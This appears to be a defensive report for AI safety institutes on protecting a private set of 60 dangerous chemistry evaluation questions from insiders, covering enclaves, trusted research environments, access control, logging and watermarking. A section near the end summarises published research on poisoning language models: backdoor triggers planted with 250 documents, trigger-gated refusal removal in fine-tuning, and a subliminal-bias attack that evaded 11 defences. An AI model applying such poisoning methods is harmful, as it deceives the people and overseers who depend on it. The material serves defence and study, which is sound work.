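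Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD has since added defences against some attacks on memory, but *TEE Anchor* says that a proper fix requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware. Servers already in use will therefore stay vulnerable to anyone who can open them. A guarded data centre makes it harder to reach the servers, so the institute still depends on the provider's locks and staff checks, even though it chose a TEE to trust the provider less.

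An institute can reduce the risk of forged attestations by recording the identities of the chips it rents and releasing keys only to those chips. An attestation key stolen from another machine would then be useless, but this does not help if the attacker has opened the rented server itself.

In May 2026, an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors removed the need to open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that ran custom code on the chip's security processor and extracted the secret used to derive its attestation keys. This is more serious for a tenant than an interposer, because a provider's administrator could do it remotely. Milan dates from 2021, so an institute should ask which processor it will get and refuse Milan for sensitive work.

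### The researcher inside

A TEE protects data from the host but not from an authorised researcher, who sees the questions in readable form and can copy or photograph them. Someone who has stolen the researcher's login can do the same. Confidential computing would not have stopped Williams or Ding, who had permission to open what they took. It might have hindered Schulte, who abused administrator privileges, but only if someone else had held the encryption keys.

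A TEE also does not separate users who share a program inside it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, used a known flaw in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, to make one user's name appear in another user's answer. Attestation would not have caught a flaw like this in approved software, because the hash would have matched. Their system encrypts each user's data with a separate key and tracks who owns each region of GPU memory. Combined with confidential mode, it reduced throughput by up to 7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster.

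### Keys, TEEs or your own machines

Plain key management, with a separate encryption key for each project held outside the cluster, is the cheapest protection and the first one to set up. The key service gives a key to an approved job for a limited time and logs the request. Old backups and forgotten copies are unreadable without the key. When the project ends, the institute can delete the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, wherever it is stored. Deleting the key does not protect unencrypted copies that jobs may have left on local disks or in logs. An administrator can also read the data in memory while a job runs.

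For most private question sets, key management on a reserved node is probably enough if the institute trusts its provider. None of the three thefts described earlier involved a cloud provider's staff, though three cases are too few to show how common such theft is. A TEE makes more sense when the institute can't choose or vet the provider, or when a partner refuses to let the host see its data. It suits work that fits on one GPU, or on one server of B200s. An institute that already has a key service has part of what it needs for a TEE, which adds attestation as a condition for releasing the key.

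An institute that owns its hardware does not have to trust a cloud provider and keeps RDMA at full speed, so owning is the better choice for training sensitive models across several servers. The institute must then guard the room, vet whoever repairs the machines and wipe failed drives itself. If it puts the servers in a commercial data centre, that company's staff can still reach them, and a locked cage may protect the data better than confidential mode. The institute's own administrators can still read everything in memory unless it also runs a TEE on its servers and has someone else control the key server.

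## How can researchers use data that they may not copy?

The measures in the last two sections keep outsiders, other projects and the people who run the machines away from the researcher's 60 hardest questions. Her colleagues still need to work with those questions. If she emails the file to a colleague, none of those measures protect the copy on the colleague's laptop. An institute can avoid this by letting people use data without giving them a copy, but every way of doing so makes some research harder.

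### Five ways to give access

The table lists five designs, from least to most restrictive. The custodian is whoever controls the dataset, who may be the institute or an outside partner.

| Design | What the researcher gets | What she can do | What she can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download under agreement | A full copy, in return for signed promises | Any research | Nothing is technically out of reach |
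| Use in place | Access to the files on one cluster | Read and edit questions, test models, fine-tune | Work on a laptop or another cluster |
| Closed workspace | A remote screen with no internet and no way to copy files out | The same work, with reviewed results | Use online tools, or models that run elsewhere |
| Submitted code | Made-up sample data and reviewed results | Score a model, count errors, train by a fixed recipe | Read the questions or see why a model failed |
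| Test run by the custodian | A score | Compare models | Change the test or examine single answers |

A download agreement relies on trust. The custodian can check who is requesting the data and take legal action over a breach, but can't see what happens on the recipient's machine. Using the data where it is stored avoids most of these copies, but someone who can open a file on a cluster can usually copy it out over the connection they logged in with.

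A closed workspace blocks that route. It also creates a problem for safety institutes, because some of the models they test run only on a developer's servers. To test such a model on the 60 questions, an institute has to connect the workspace to the developer's servers, which then receive every question. The institute must either get the developer to promise not to keep the questions or limit the workspace to models whose weights it holds.

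A researcher can submit code to be run on data she may not copy. She writes the program using made-up questions in the same format as the real ones. The data's custodian then runs it on the real questions and checks the results before releasing them. She can score a model this way, but she can't find out why it got a particular question wrong.

Even a bare score reveals something about the data if a researcher can request it repeatedly. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that several summaries of the same data can reveal more together than each does alone. Suppose a researcher's program answers 60 questions with four options each, and the custodian returns only the number of correct answers. She can work out the whole answer key in at most 121 runs by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changes. The custodian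 can prevent this by limiting the number of runs.

A custodian who runs the whole test needs access to the model, and a developer may not want to hand over an unreleased one. A TEE that releases both the questions and the weights only to an approved test program could protect both sides, though it has the weaknesses described in the last section.

### The trusted research environment

In a trusted research environment (TRE), researchers work with data in a closed workspace or submit code to be run on it, and everything that leaves is reviewed. TREs were developed mainly for health data, because researchers wanted to study patient records that could not be shared safely. Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank and a US collection of COVID-19 records as evidence that the approach works at scale, though not yet for large AI training runs.

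Most TREs organise their rules under five headings, called the Five Safes. For the 60 chemistry questions, they might mean:

- **Safe people:** the institute has checked each user's identity and trained them in handling the data.
- **Safe projects:** someone outside the project has approved its purpose.
- **Safe data:** the workspace holds only what the project needs, so a project on synthesis gets the 20 questions about synthesis.
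- **Safe settings:** the workspace has no internet access, and staff control which software users can install.
- **Safe outputs:** a reviewer checks every result before it leaves.

Under the last heading, TRE staff must check each proposed output independently of the researcher, as *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) explains. The researcher puts a file in an outgoing area, often called an airlock. A reviewer opens the file and either releases it or returns it for changes, and the system records the decision. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, guidance from the national institute for health data, advises reviewers to assume that anything they release could eventually become public. It also calls for providers to document how they check outputs and to let researchers appeal.

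DARE UK's *Standardised Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE)* gives British TREs a common specification. *A UK Specification for Trusted Research Environments* (Sood, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes its four pillars, 28 capabilities and 160 statements, which operators can compare their systems with. SATRE requires TREs to limit who can take data out, agree on the expected outputs early, keep outputs to a minimum and have a procedure for outputs that people can't read. Version 2.0 adds controls on the outputs of AI models.

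An institute can use SATRE as a checklist, but it has to rewrite the test for a safe output. A health reviewer mainly looks for information that could identify a patient, such as a table cell that counts only two people. A recipe for a nerve agent would pass that test because it doesn't identify anyone. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that reviewers also block dangerous sequences, protocols that someone could carry out, and advice on improving them.

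Output checking requires a reviewer who knows enough chemistry to recognise a dangerous detail, and that reviewer becomes one more person who has read it. A small institute may have nobody qualified outside the project. Long transcripts are also slow to read. SOCRATES, a project that DARE UK supports, has been looking for ways to scale up output checking since September 2025. Until better tools exist, an institute can save reviewers time by exporting scores and short summaries and leaving the transcripts in the workspace.

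### One job through FRIDGE

TREs seldom have enough GPUs for large models, and the supercomputers that do seldom have a TRE's controls. FRIDGE, the system that the Bristol team runs on Isambard-AI, connects the two. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, led the project with £399,999 of funding for the year to March 2026, according to DARE UK.

*FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes a setup in which the supercomputer's host separates a group of nodes from the internet and from the rest of the machine. The organisation that runs an existing TRE (the home TRE) then takes control of those nodes and connects them to its own system through a secure tunnel. The home TRE's rules on people, projects and outputs also cover the borrowed nodes.

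Watson and colleagues describe the parts that a job passes through. If the researcher's institute had a TRE of this kind, a test of the 60 questions on a large model would go like this:

1. She works in her home TRE, where only a small group of approved researchers may send jobs to the supercomputer. She chooses a ready-made template, which already contains the settings for the fast network.
2. The request leaves through the home TRE's single public address and arrives at the access network, the outer of two networks on the supercomputer.
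3. A proxy on the access network passes the request inward. A store on the same network supplies approved container images, so the job doesn't have to fetch software from the internet.
4. FRIDGE's control software on the isolated network, the inner one, receives the request and starts the containers. The isolated network has no direct connection to the public internet.
5. The containers read the questions from encrypted volumes on their own nodes, run the model and exchange data over a part of the fast network that other jobs can't use.
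6. The results return through the proxy to the home TRE, whose staff review them before anything goes further.

Someone who breaks into the access network has still not reached the data, and a program on the isolated network can't upload a file directly to a website.

Watson and colleagues assessed FRIDGE by submitting a typical research job. The job ran without the user configuring the network, and the storage was adequate for demonstrations. The weaknesses described earlier also apply here. The fix for one of them automatically deletes old job records, but an auditor needs those records to see who ran what. The team plans to look into archiving them. The assessment covered networking, storage and running jobs, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would catch a dangerous output.

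The host also remains a risk. Watson and colleagues describe the separated nodes as opaque to the host, but O'Reilly explains that the host could technically look inside, although its agreement legally forbids this, and that FRIDGE may not be enough for highly sensitive data. A follow-on project, TRUSTEE, is testing confidential computing to close this gap. Until it does, an institute that wouldn't trust the supercomputer's administrators with the 60 questions should run them on its own reserved server.

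### Capping the transfer rate

Some institutes may want a simpler control that lets data out but caps the transfer rate. The cap gives monitoring staff time to notice a theft and stop it. A transfer takes as long as the file's size divided by the rate.

| Material | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 50 bytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model's weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | About 634 years |
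| Dataset | 50 megabytes | 50 seconds | 11.6 days |
| Exploit | 20 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

Capping outbound transfers at 1 megabyte a second works well for the weights. Researchers can still send out ordinary results, but a thief would need about 12 days of uninterrupted transfer to copy the weights. Under the same cap, a thief could copy the dataset in less than a minute, which is too short for anyone to read an alert and act on it.

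Delaying the dataset as long as the weights would require a cap of 50 bytes a second. An honest researcher would then wait about 11 hours to export a 2-megabyte transcript, while the exploit would still take less than seven minutes to send. To delay the exploit by 11.6 days, the institute would need a cap of one byte every 50 seconds. At that rate, the line "41 of 60 correct" would take more than 13 minutes to send.

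Rate limits therefore suit model weights and are a sensible guard against bulk downloading, as in BDL-1, but they fail for small files. To protect small files such as exploits and question sets, the institute has to block outgoing connections and have someone check each file's contents. A rate limit also applies only to the connection on which an administrator sets it, so it doesn't stop someone from copying files to a portable drive.

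### Leaving by a glance at a screen

A reader can also take a small dataset out without transferring a file. The closest published parallel is RAND's work on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that an insight's value has little to do with how hard it is to steal. Some of the most important ideas in AI can be explained in a short conversation, so they lack the "size defense" that protects model weights.

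The study lists 44 ways to steal insights. Six are new compared with RAND's earlier work on weights, including shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen in person) and drawing people out in conversation. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers at 46 companies in eight countries tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of all attempts took under 15 minutes. Capturing any sensitive information counted as success, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone could take a whole dataset this way. But a researcher allowed to read the 60 questions could photograph them all in ten minutes, at ten seconds each.

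RAND's benchmark for stopping insiders and criminal groups includes limits on screenshots, printing and copying text to other programs. None of these stops someone from photographing the screen with a phone. The next level up, meant to stop leading state agencies, bans outside devices from some research areas and requires two people to open the most sensitive material. Among the experts RAND consulted, those from intelligence agencies mostly thought physical measures at this level were essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost. The benchmarks rest largely on the judgement of 20 experts, and nobody has measured how much theft they prevent.

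A dataset differs from an insight, such as a training technique, in two ways. Someone who steals a training technique needs GPUs and engineers to profit from it, while the chemistry notes might help a person who has neither. Many engineers may also need to know a training technique to do their jobs, but most people who use the 60 questions only need a score, which they can get by submitting code. The strongest reason to prefer submitted code is that these people never have to read the questions, since no export review can check what a reader remembers.

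### When the result is a trained model

If the researcher fine-tunes a model on the questions and notes inside a closed workspace and asks to take the weights out, the reviewer won't be able to read them. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) explains that output checks suit trained models poorly because trusted research environments (TREs) created them for tables and graphs that people can understand. TREs have often refused to release models at all, which prevents other scientists from reproducing the work.

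A model may memorise some of its training data, which anyone with the weights could then recover. Brännvall and colleagues, writing about personal data, describe three kinds of evidence about this risk.

Training records, such as how many times each entry was used, provide indirect evidence. They are easy to collect but don't measure the model itself.

A reviewer can test whether a model reveals its training data by attacking it. In an extraction test, the reviewer gives the model the beginning of a note from the training data and checks whether it supplies the rest. In a membership inference test, the reviewer uses the model's response to an entry to guess whether that entry was in the training data. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, software that runs simulated attacks like these before a model is released. It can also assess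 some risks before training, so a team can avoid using GPU time on a model that would probably fail.

A successful attack is good evidence of a leak, but a failed one may mean only that the attack was weak. Suppose the model has memorised five of the 60 notes and the reviewer's attack has a one-in-20 chance of detecting each. The attack will miss all five about 77% of the time. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want testers to try each method first on models where they know the answer, and to report the smallest leak it can detect. A reviewer could do this by training a practice model on harmless notes, repeating some until the model memorises them, and counting how many of those the attack finds.

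Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee, usually differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any single entry can affect the result. In its basic form, adding or removing one entry can't make any outcome more than *e*^ε times as likely, where ε is a number the researcher chooses. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so a single entry has little effect on which model training produces.

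That guarantee suits a patient who worries about one record, but it protects dual-use material much less. The limit for a group of entries grows with the size of the group. For all 60 questions together it is *e*^(60 × 0.1), or about 403, which is too high to give much protection. Privacy rules also generally accept a model that has learned a pattern common to the whole dataset, such as a link between smoking and disease. In the chemistry notes, the common pattern may be what the institute wants to keep secret.

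The reviewer therefore has to test what the model can do as well as what it has memorised.

| Question | How to test it | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model recite the notes? | Prompt it with the start of each one | Other prompts may still bring them out |
| Can someone tell which entries it trained on? | Membership inference | The attack may be too weak, especially for single entries |
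| Has it learned the chemistry? | Ask new questions about the same steps, before and after training | Better prompts or more fine-tuning may reveal more |
| Has someone hidden data in the weights? | No reliable general test exists | Almost everything |

A dishonest researcher could hide a 20-kilobyte exploit in a 140-gigabyte checkpoint by slightly changing some of the weights. The exploit would take up about one seven-millionth of the file and need not affect the model's answers. Memorisation tests aren't meant to catch this. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), which offers developers a way to audit models of DNA before release, explicitly excludes attackers who can modify the training process, as an insider who trains the model can.

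These gaps support the earlier rule that such a model stays inside the workspace, where colleagues can query it through a shared service. Brännvall and colleagues note that a provider can withdraw a query service later but cannot take back weights it has shared.

### Canary strings and marked copies

Some research needs a real copy, so custodians also mark their data to recognise it later. One such mark is a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can search for it and drop any page that contains it before they train a model. If a finished model can complete the string, it was probably trained on such a page, though that page may only have discussed the string. BIG-bench, a public benchmark from 2022, included a canary string in its files. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4's training data still contained parts of BIG-bench.

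A canary string can also help inside an institute, where a filter on outgoing traffic can block any file that contains it. This would catch a researcher who attaches the wrong file to an email, but a thief can delete the string. Every entry should contain the string, because people often copy a few questions and leave out the top of the file. Test programs should remove it before they send a question to a model and put it back in the transcript.

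RAND's benchmark for stopping state agencies includes giving each user or team a slightly different copy, so that a leaked version can be traced to its source. The researcher could write two harmless wordings of each of the 60 questions and choose between them at random for each reader. If ten questions leak, an innocent reader's copy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. With eight readers, the chance that any of the seven innocent ones matches is below 1%. These differences in wording are harder to remove than a hidden tag in the file, and unlike the tag, they survive a photograph of the screen. Small changes in wording can affect a model's score, so official tests should always use the same master copy.

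A thief can defeat these watermarks by rewriting the questions, or by comparing two readers' copies to find the differences. A match shows only whose copy leaked, not who leaked it, because the reader's login may have been stolen. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that watermarks should also be hard to plant to frame someone. They suggest giving each decoy record in a dataset a subtle impossibility, such as a protein that would not fold, so that a thief learns nothing from it. The institute has to keep decoys out of its own scoring, or they will distort the results.

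All these marks depend on somebody seeing the leaked copy. They work best against accidental leaks and against models trained on leaked benchmarks, because both tend to be discovered. They are of little use against a thief who keeps the CBRN questions private.

Benchmark custodians already use the designs at both ends of the table. Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, is free to download, which adds little risk because the competitions had already made the tasks public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has kept its Virology Capabilities Test private and let selected AI developers use it. The chemistry researcher can likewise use a different design for each of her two sets. Partners who sign an agreement can download the 340 textbook questions, each with a canary string. For the other 60, she runs the test herself and sends back a score. If a developer's staff need to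 read a question to fix a safeguard, they can do so in the closed workspace with their phones outside the room.

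## What limits the damage an insider can do?

A few people have to read the researcher's 60 hardest questions, and somebody has to run the cluster that stores them. The institute has to give these people access, but it can limit what each of them can reach, for how long, and how much they can do alone. It can also keep records so that it can detect misuse afterwards.

### One person's access, from hiring to departure

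Suppose the institute hires a chemist for six months to improve the notes on the 60 questions, and vets her before she starts. Standard commercial checks usually cover only criminal records and past jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They can catch a fraud conviction or an invented employer, but they miss debts that would make her easy to blackmail, or contacts with a foreign intelligence service. Government clearance investigations cover both, but an institute can't simply order one.

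Remote hiring adds the risk that an applicant is impersonating someone else. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got US technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Checking the chemist's passport in person before she sees any sensitive file makes such impersonation much harder.

Because vetting goes out of date, Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating it periodically and whenever someone's access grows significantly. The US government vets its cleared staff continuously under its Trusted Workforce 2.0 programme (*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, 2026).

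Next, the project's lead requests that the chemist have access to the 60 questions until a fixed date, and someone outside the project approves the request. The chemist gets no access to the institute's exploits, so neither she nor a thief with her login can take them. This protection fails when projects are defined too broadly. For example, approval for "CBRN evaluation" might open every weapons dataset the institute has.

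Even within the project, her permission can be limited to the times she needs it. If each approval lasts eight hours and she needs 20 of them in six months, her account can open the questions for 160 hours out of about 4,400, or 4% of the time, so a stolen password will usually not open them. But malware on her laptop can open them during the next approval, and any copy she makes remains after the permission expires. A test that runs for three days outlasts an eight-hour approval, so it needs its own permission, tied to that program. Otherwise she will ask for a week's access each time.

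While she works, the system logs which questions she opens, when, and from which machine. The log is misleading if she shares her login. In the talk *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that Edward Snowden got passwords from colleagues at the US National Security Agency by claiming he needed them for his job. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, answers that a password alone would no longer be enough, because every sensitive network now requires another proof of identity. A physical security key is harder to share than a password, but people can still lend one, as a colleague scanned Ding's badge for him at Google.

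Every three months, the project's lead reviews who has access. This catches people who have moved to other work and kept their old permissions. The review works better if access lapses unless the lead renews it, so that a busy lead who skips the review doesn't leave old permissions in place. The review also has to cover automated accounts and group memberships, which can give someone access without their name appearing beside the dataset.

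When the chemist leaves, the institute must do more than disable her login. Kubernetes has no built-in way to cancel one user's certificate before it expires, so an administrator must also delete the permissions attached to her name. Her running jobs may continue to read the data until someone stops them. The institute must also get her laptop back and replace any shared password she knew and any key she created for a developer's model. None of this removes what she remembers or copied earlier. Ding uploaded files only weeks before he resigned, so the institute should examine a departing user's transfers over the past several months.

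### Two-person approval

Some actions are dangerous enough to require two people. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this rule for access to model weights. An employee requesting access must log in with a physical security key and write a justification, and a second person must approve the request in real time. The permission expires automatically.

Suppose each of five administrators has a 2% chance in a given year of becoming a threat, either by choice or because someone steals their login. If the chances are independent, the calculation is:

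- No administrator becomes a threat: 0.98⁵, or 90.4%.
- At least one does: 100% minus 90.4%, or 9.6%.
- Exactly one does: 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.2%.
- At least two do: 9.6% minus 9.2%, or 0.4%.

Requiring two administrators therefore makes the attack about 25 times less likely to be possible.

A phishing campaign breaks the assumption of independence, because a fake login page that fools one administrator may fool the others. Managing all five administrators' laptops with the same software also breaks it, because an attacker who takes over that software controls all five accounts at once. Suppose half of each person's 2% risk comes from a single event that would affect all five. The chance that at least one administrator becomes a threat falls to 5.9%, but the chance that at least two do rises to 1.1%. The second approval then reduces the risk only about fivefold.

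Phishing-resistant security keys help, because they check the website's address before they respond. Approvers can also use a separate device that the laptop software doesn't manage. Keeping the list of approvers short helps too. If each of 20 administrators has a 2% chance of becoming a threat, the chance that at least two do is 6%, even if the risks are independent.

The second person also has to pay attention. Someone who gets 30 requests a day that all say "debugging" will probably approve them without reading them. A request should name the file, the task and the time needed, and the approver shouldn't report to the requester. At Trenchant, few employees would have refused a request from Williams, their general manager.

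The second person's approval covers only the start of the work, so once the chemist has permission to open the questions, she can misuse that access alone. For a rare action such as moving a checkpoint off the cluster, the second person can approve the exact file and destination instead of a period of access.

### Administrators and their logs

An administrator may be able to skip all these steps by changing the system that enforces them. Splitting administrative duties among different people makes this harder. The person who runs the cluster shouldn't be able to approve their own access, control the encryption keys or delete the logs.

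Each node sends every log entry straight to a separate account that the cluster's administrators do not control. The account accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions for a fixed period. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so a missing entry breaks the chain.

Someone with full control of a node can still stop it from sending log entries or make it send false ones. The log service should therefore raise an alarm when a node stops sending entries. A second record kept elsewhere can help reveal false entries. For example, if the key server released the key to the 60 questions at 2 a.m. and the node's log shows nobody working then, someone should investigate.

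Kelly recommends that the people who look for insiders be somewhat independent of the security department, so that the security staff aren't investigating themselves. Companies separate their auditors from their managers for the same reason.

Administrators sometimes need to act at once, for example when the login system fails during a training run. Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, uses a sealed account that skips the normal approval. Using it immediately alerts several people. Afterwards, someone else compares the logs with the administrator's explanation and replaces the account's password. These checks fail if emergency access becomes routine, because people stop reading the alerts. If the account is used every week, the normal process is probably too slow and needs fixing.

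### When one engineer holds every key

These rules assume several administrators, but a small institute may have one engineer who built the cluster and knows every password. Young AI companies have often started work on security late. In March 2024 the lawyer John Carlin said that smaller ones hadn't thought about insider threats at all, according to Paul, Weiss' *New Crop of AI Startups More Vulnerable to Insider Threats*. He first suggested two inexpensive steps, listing the proprietary data the company holds and contacting the nearest FBI office.

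One engineer can't provide two-person control, but the institute can involve other people in a few important actions:

- The engineer uses an ordinary account for daily work and a separate one for administration.
- Log copies go to an account that a director or an outside firm controls.
- The cluster's settings are in files, and a researcher who can read code reviews each change before it takes effect.
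- An engineer at a partner institute approves access to the most sensitive data.

A director with no technical training can also approve requests, but can judge only whether the reason makes sense. That check would still stop a thief who has the engineer's login but no plausible reason for the request.

The engineer might also fall ill, so someone else must be able to recover the master key. Giving the director a full copy would create a second person who could act alone. Secret sharing avoids this. Imagine the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The institute picks a random line through that height and gives the engineer, the director and a board member one other point each. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, while one point fits infinitely many lines. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single point gives no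 clue at all.)

None of this stops the engineer from reading a file in a node's memory while a job runs. If that risk is unacceptable for the 60 questions, the institute should run them at a partner with more staff.

### Keeping code, data and models unaltered

An insider can also do damage without taking anything, for example by changing the answer key of the chemistry test. Three controls make this easier to detect.

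A digital signature shows which key signed a piece of code. The author's computer hashes the change and signs the hash with a private key, and the cluster uses the matching public key to check the signature before it runs the code. For the code behind its security systems and model weights, Anthropic requires signed changes, assigns ownership of each critical part to a team, and adds a second review for some changes. It also signs the programs it builds, using a framework called SLSA.

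A hash can protect a dataset or checkpoint from undetected changes. After two chemists check the answer key, the researcher stores its hash somewhere the cluster's administrators can't write. The test program recomputes the hash before each run and stops if it differs from the stored one. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 140-gigabyte checkpoint takes about two minutes and 20 seconds, a small delay before a job that may last for days.

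A provenance record lists where a file came from, who changed it, and which code and data produced it, with a hash for each. If the chemist finds a genuine error in the answer key, a colleague signs the corrected version, and the records show which earlier test results used the old version and need redoing.

| Control | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed code | Changes from anyone without a trusted key | Harmful code from a trusted author, or from someone with a stolen key |
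| Hashed data and checkpoints | Any change since someone recorded the hash | Anything already wrong at that time |
| Recorded provenance | Files with no known source, and results that used a bad file | False entries by whoever made the file |

### How few documents it takes to poison a model

A hash check has to cover the entire dataset because small changes to training data can have large effects. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour. If that behaviour is a backdoor, it appears only after a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it.

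Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned training documents it takes to plant a simple backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. Training on 250 such documents made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but 100 documents were too few.

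The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If all the documents in that data were about as long as the poisoned ones, someone who read 1,000 at random would have about a 0.16% chance of finding a poisoned one.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning is closer to what a safety institute does, and an employee with write access to a shared fine-tuning set could add the poisoned examples in seconds.

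The backdoors in these experiments were simple, however. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining would survive later safety training, and further training on clean data weakened one of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested the effect of later training on a different attack, which planted opinions in the kind of public discussion that developers collect from the web. Instruction training left about 40% of the poison's effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. Earlier work that Souly and colleagues cite found the opposite, that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Since the attacks differed and 1.3 billion parameters is small by current standards, it is unclear which result applies to a frontier model.

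In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that is harder to filter out. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that referred to the target. The remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion or a grammar exercise, looked harmless, but other models trained on them still came to favour the target.

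None of 11 data-level defences consistently stopped the attack. One had a model judge each example using an exact description of the attack, and another paraphrased every answer. Testing the finished models sometimes revealed the attack, but this worked less well when a trigger controlled the behaviour.

This attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, unlike the attack of Souly and colleagues. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. Most tests used entirely poisoned data. An insider would therefore have to supply a dataset or replace much of an existing one.

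If someone alters a dataset after the institute approves it, comparing hashes will reveal the change, whether they added 250 documents or replaced half the data. If the data was already bad when the institute approved it, comparing hashes won't reveal the problem, and reading the contents may not either. The institute then has to know who produced the data and test the trained model, which is close to what Draganov and colleagues recommend.

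### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened control of sensitive information and was vetting staff more closely, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced* describes "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with others who had access. Internal systems also stayed offline unless someone approved a connection.

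OpenAI's job advert *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, online in September 2026, lists defending against insiders, encrypting checkpoints and managing passwords and keys as part of the job. This shows what the company is working on, but not how much progress it has made.

Anthropic has published more detail. Its ASL-3 security standard, which it activated in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, covers criminal groups, terrorists and "basic" insiders, with a large exception for "sophisticated" insiders and those working for a state. Anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, counts as "sophisticated", whatever their skill. Two-party control still applies to these people, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its measures are enough to stop them.

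By the same definition, nearly everyone on the chemistry project would be a sophisticated insider for the 60 questions. An institute that copied Anthropic's measures would get useful controls, but no assurance about these insiders, who matter most.

Anthropic widened the standard's exception for insiders in May 2025, shortly before the standard took effect. Until then, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the standard, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's public version history (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the latest version listed in the history took effect on 26 May 2026. The notes on these later versions don't mention the exclusion, so they don't show whether it still applies.

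People have also disagreed about whether the staff of cloud companies that host the weights count as insiders. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the definition clearly wasn't meant to include Amazon or Google employees. If so, the exception doesn't cover them, and the standard has to protect against them too. An institute can avoid this dispute by stating in its rules whether "insider" includes its server provider's staff.

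Outside estimates conflict on how well developers resist insiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claims that no company met SL3, the level that should stop insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Developers may have improved between the two estimates, but neither comes from a published audit.

### Do vetting and monitoring work?

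Nobody has good figures on how many thefts vetting or monitoring prevents. The US government has about four million clearance holders, and Kelly says he doesn't think anyone knows how its programmes compare with those of companies or other countries. Snowden's leak shows that vetted people can do great damage, but it is not a fair test of the stricter rules that followed Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks, because the government was still introducing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concludes that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

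An institute can test its own controls. With the director's permission, a volunteer tries to copy a harmless decoy file out of the protected area, and colleagues check whether an alert goes off. If the system catches ten attempts out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at that rate, it would catch ten in a row about one time in 20). This kind of test differs from a sting, which tempts unsuspecting staff to steal. Kelly says investigators normally need grounds for suspicion before they run a sting, and that he would resent being the target of a random one.

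False alarms can make monitoring useless. Suppose software checks each employee's activity every day and wrongly flags 1% of honest days. With 40 staff who each work 250 days a year, it raises about 100 false alarms a year. If a real theft happens once in ten years and the software catches 80% of thefts, only about one alarm in 1,250 is real. Whoever reads the alarms will soon stop taking them seriously.

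Narrower monitoring produces more useful alarms. If the software covers only the four people who can open the 60 questions, and wrongly flags 0.1% of their days, it raises one false alarm a year, which somebody can investigate properly. Decoy files also help, since nobody has a legitimate reason to open one. Convenient tools reduce false alarms too. Kelly says most minor violations come from people taking shortcuts to get their work done, and Shlegeris notes that constant rule-bending makes a real thief harder to spot.

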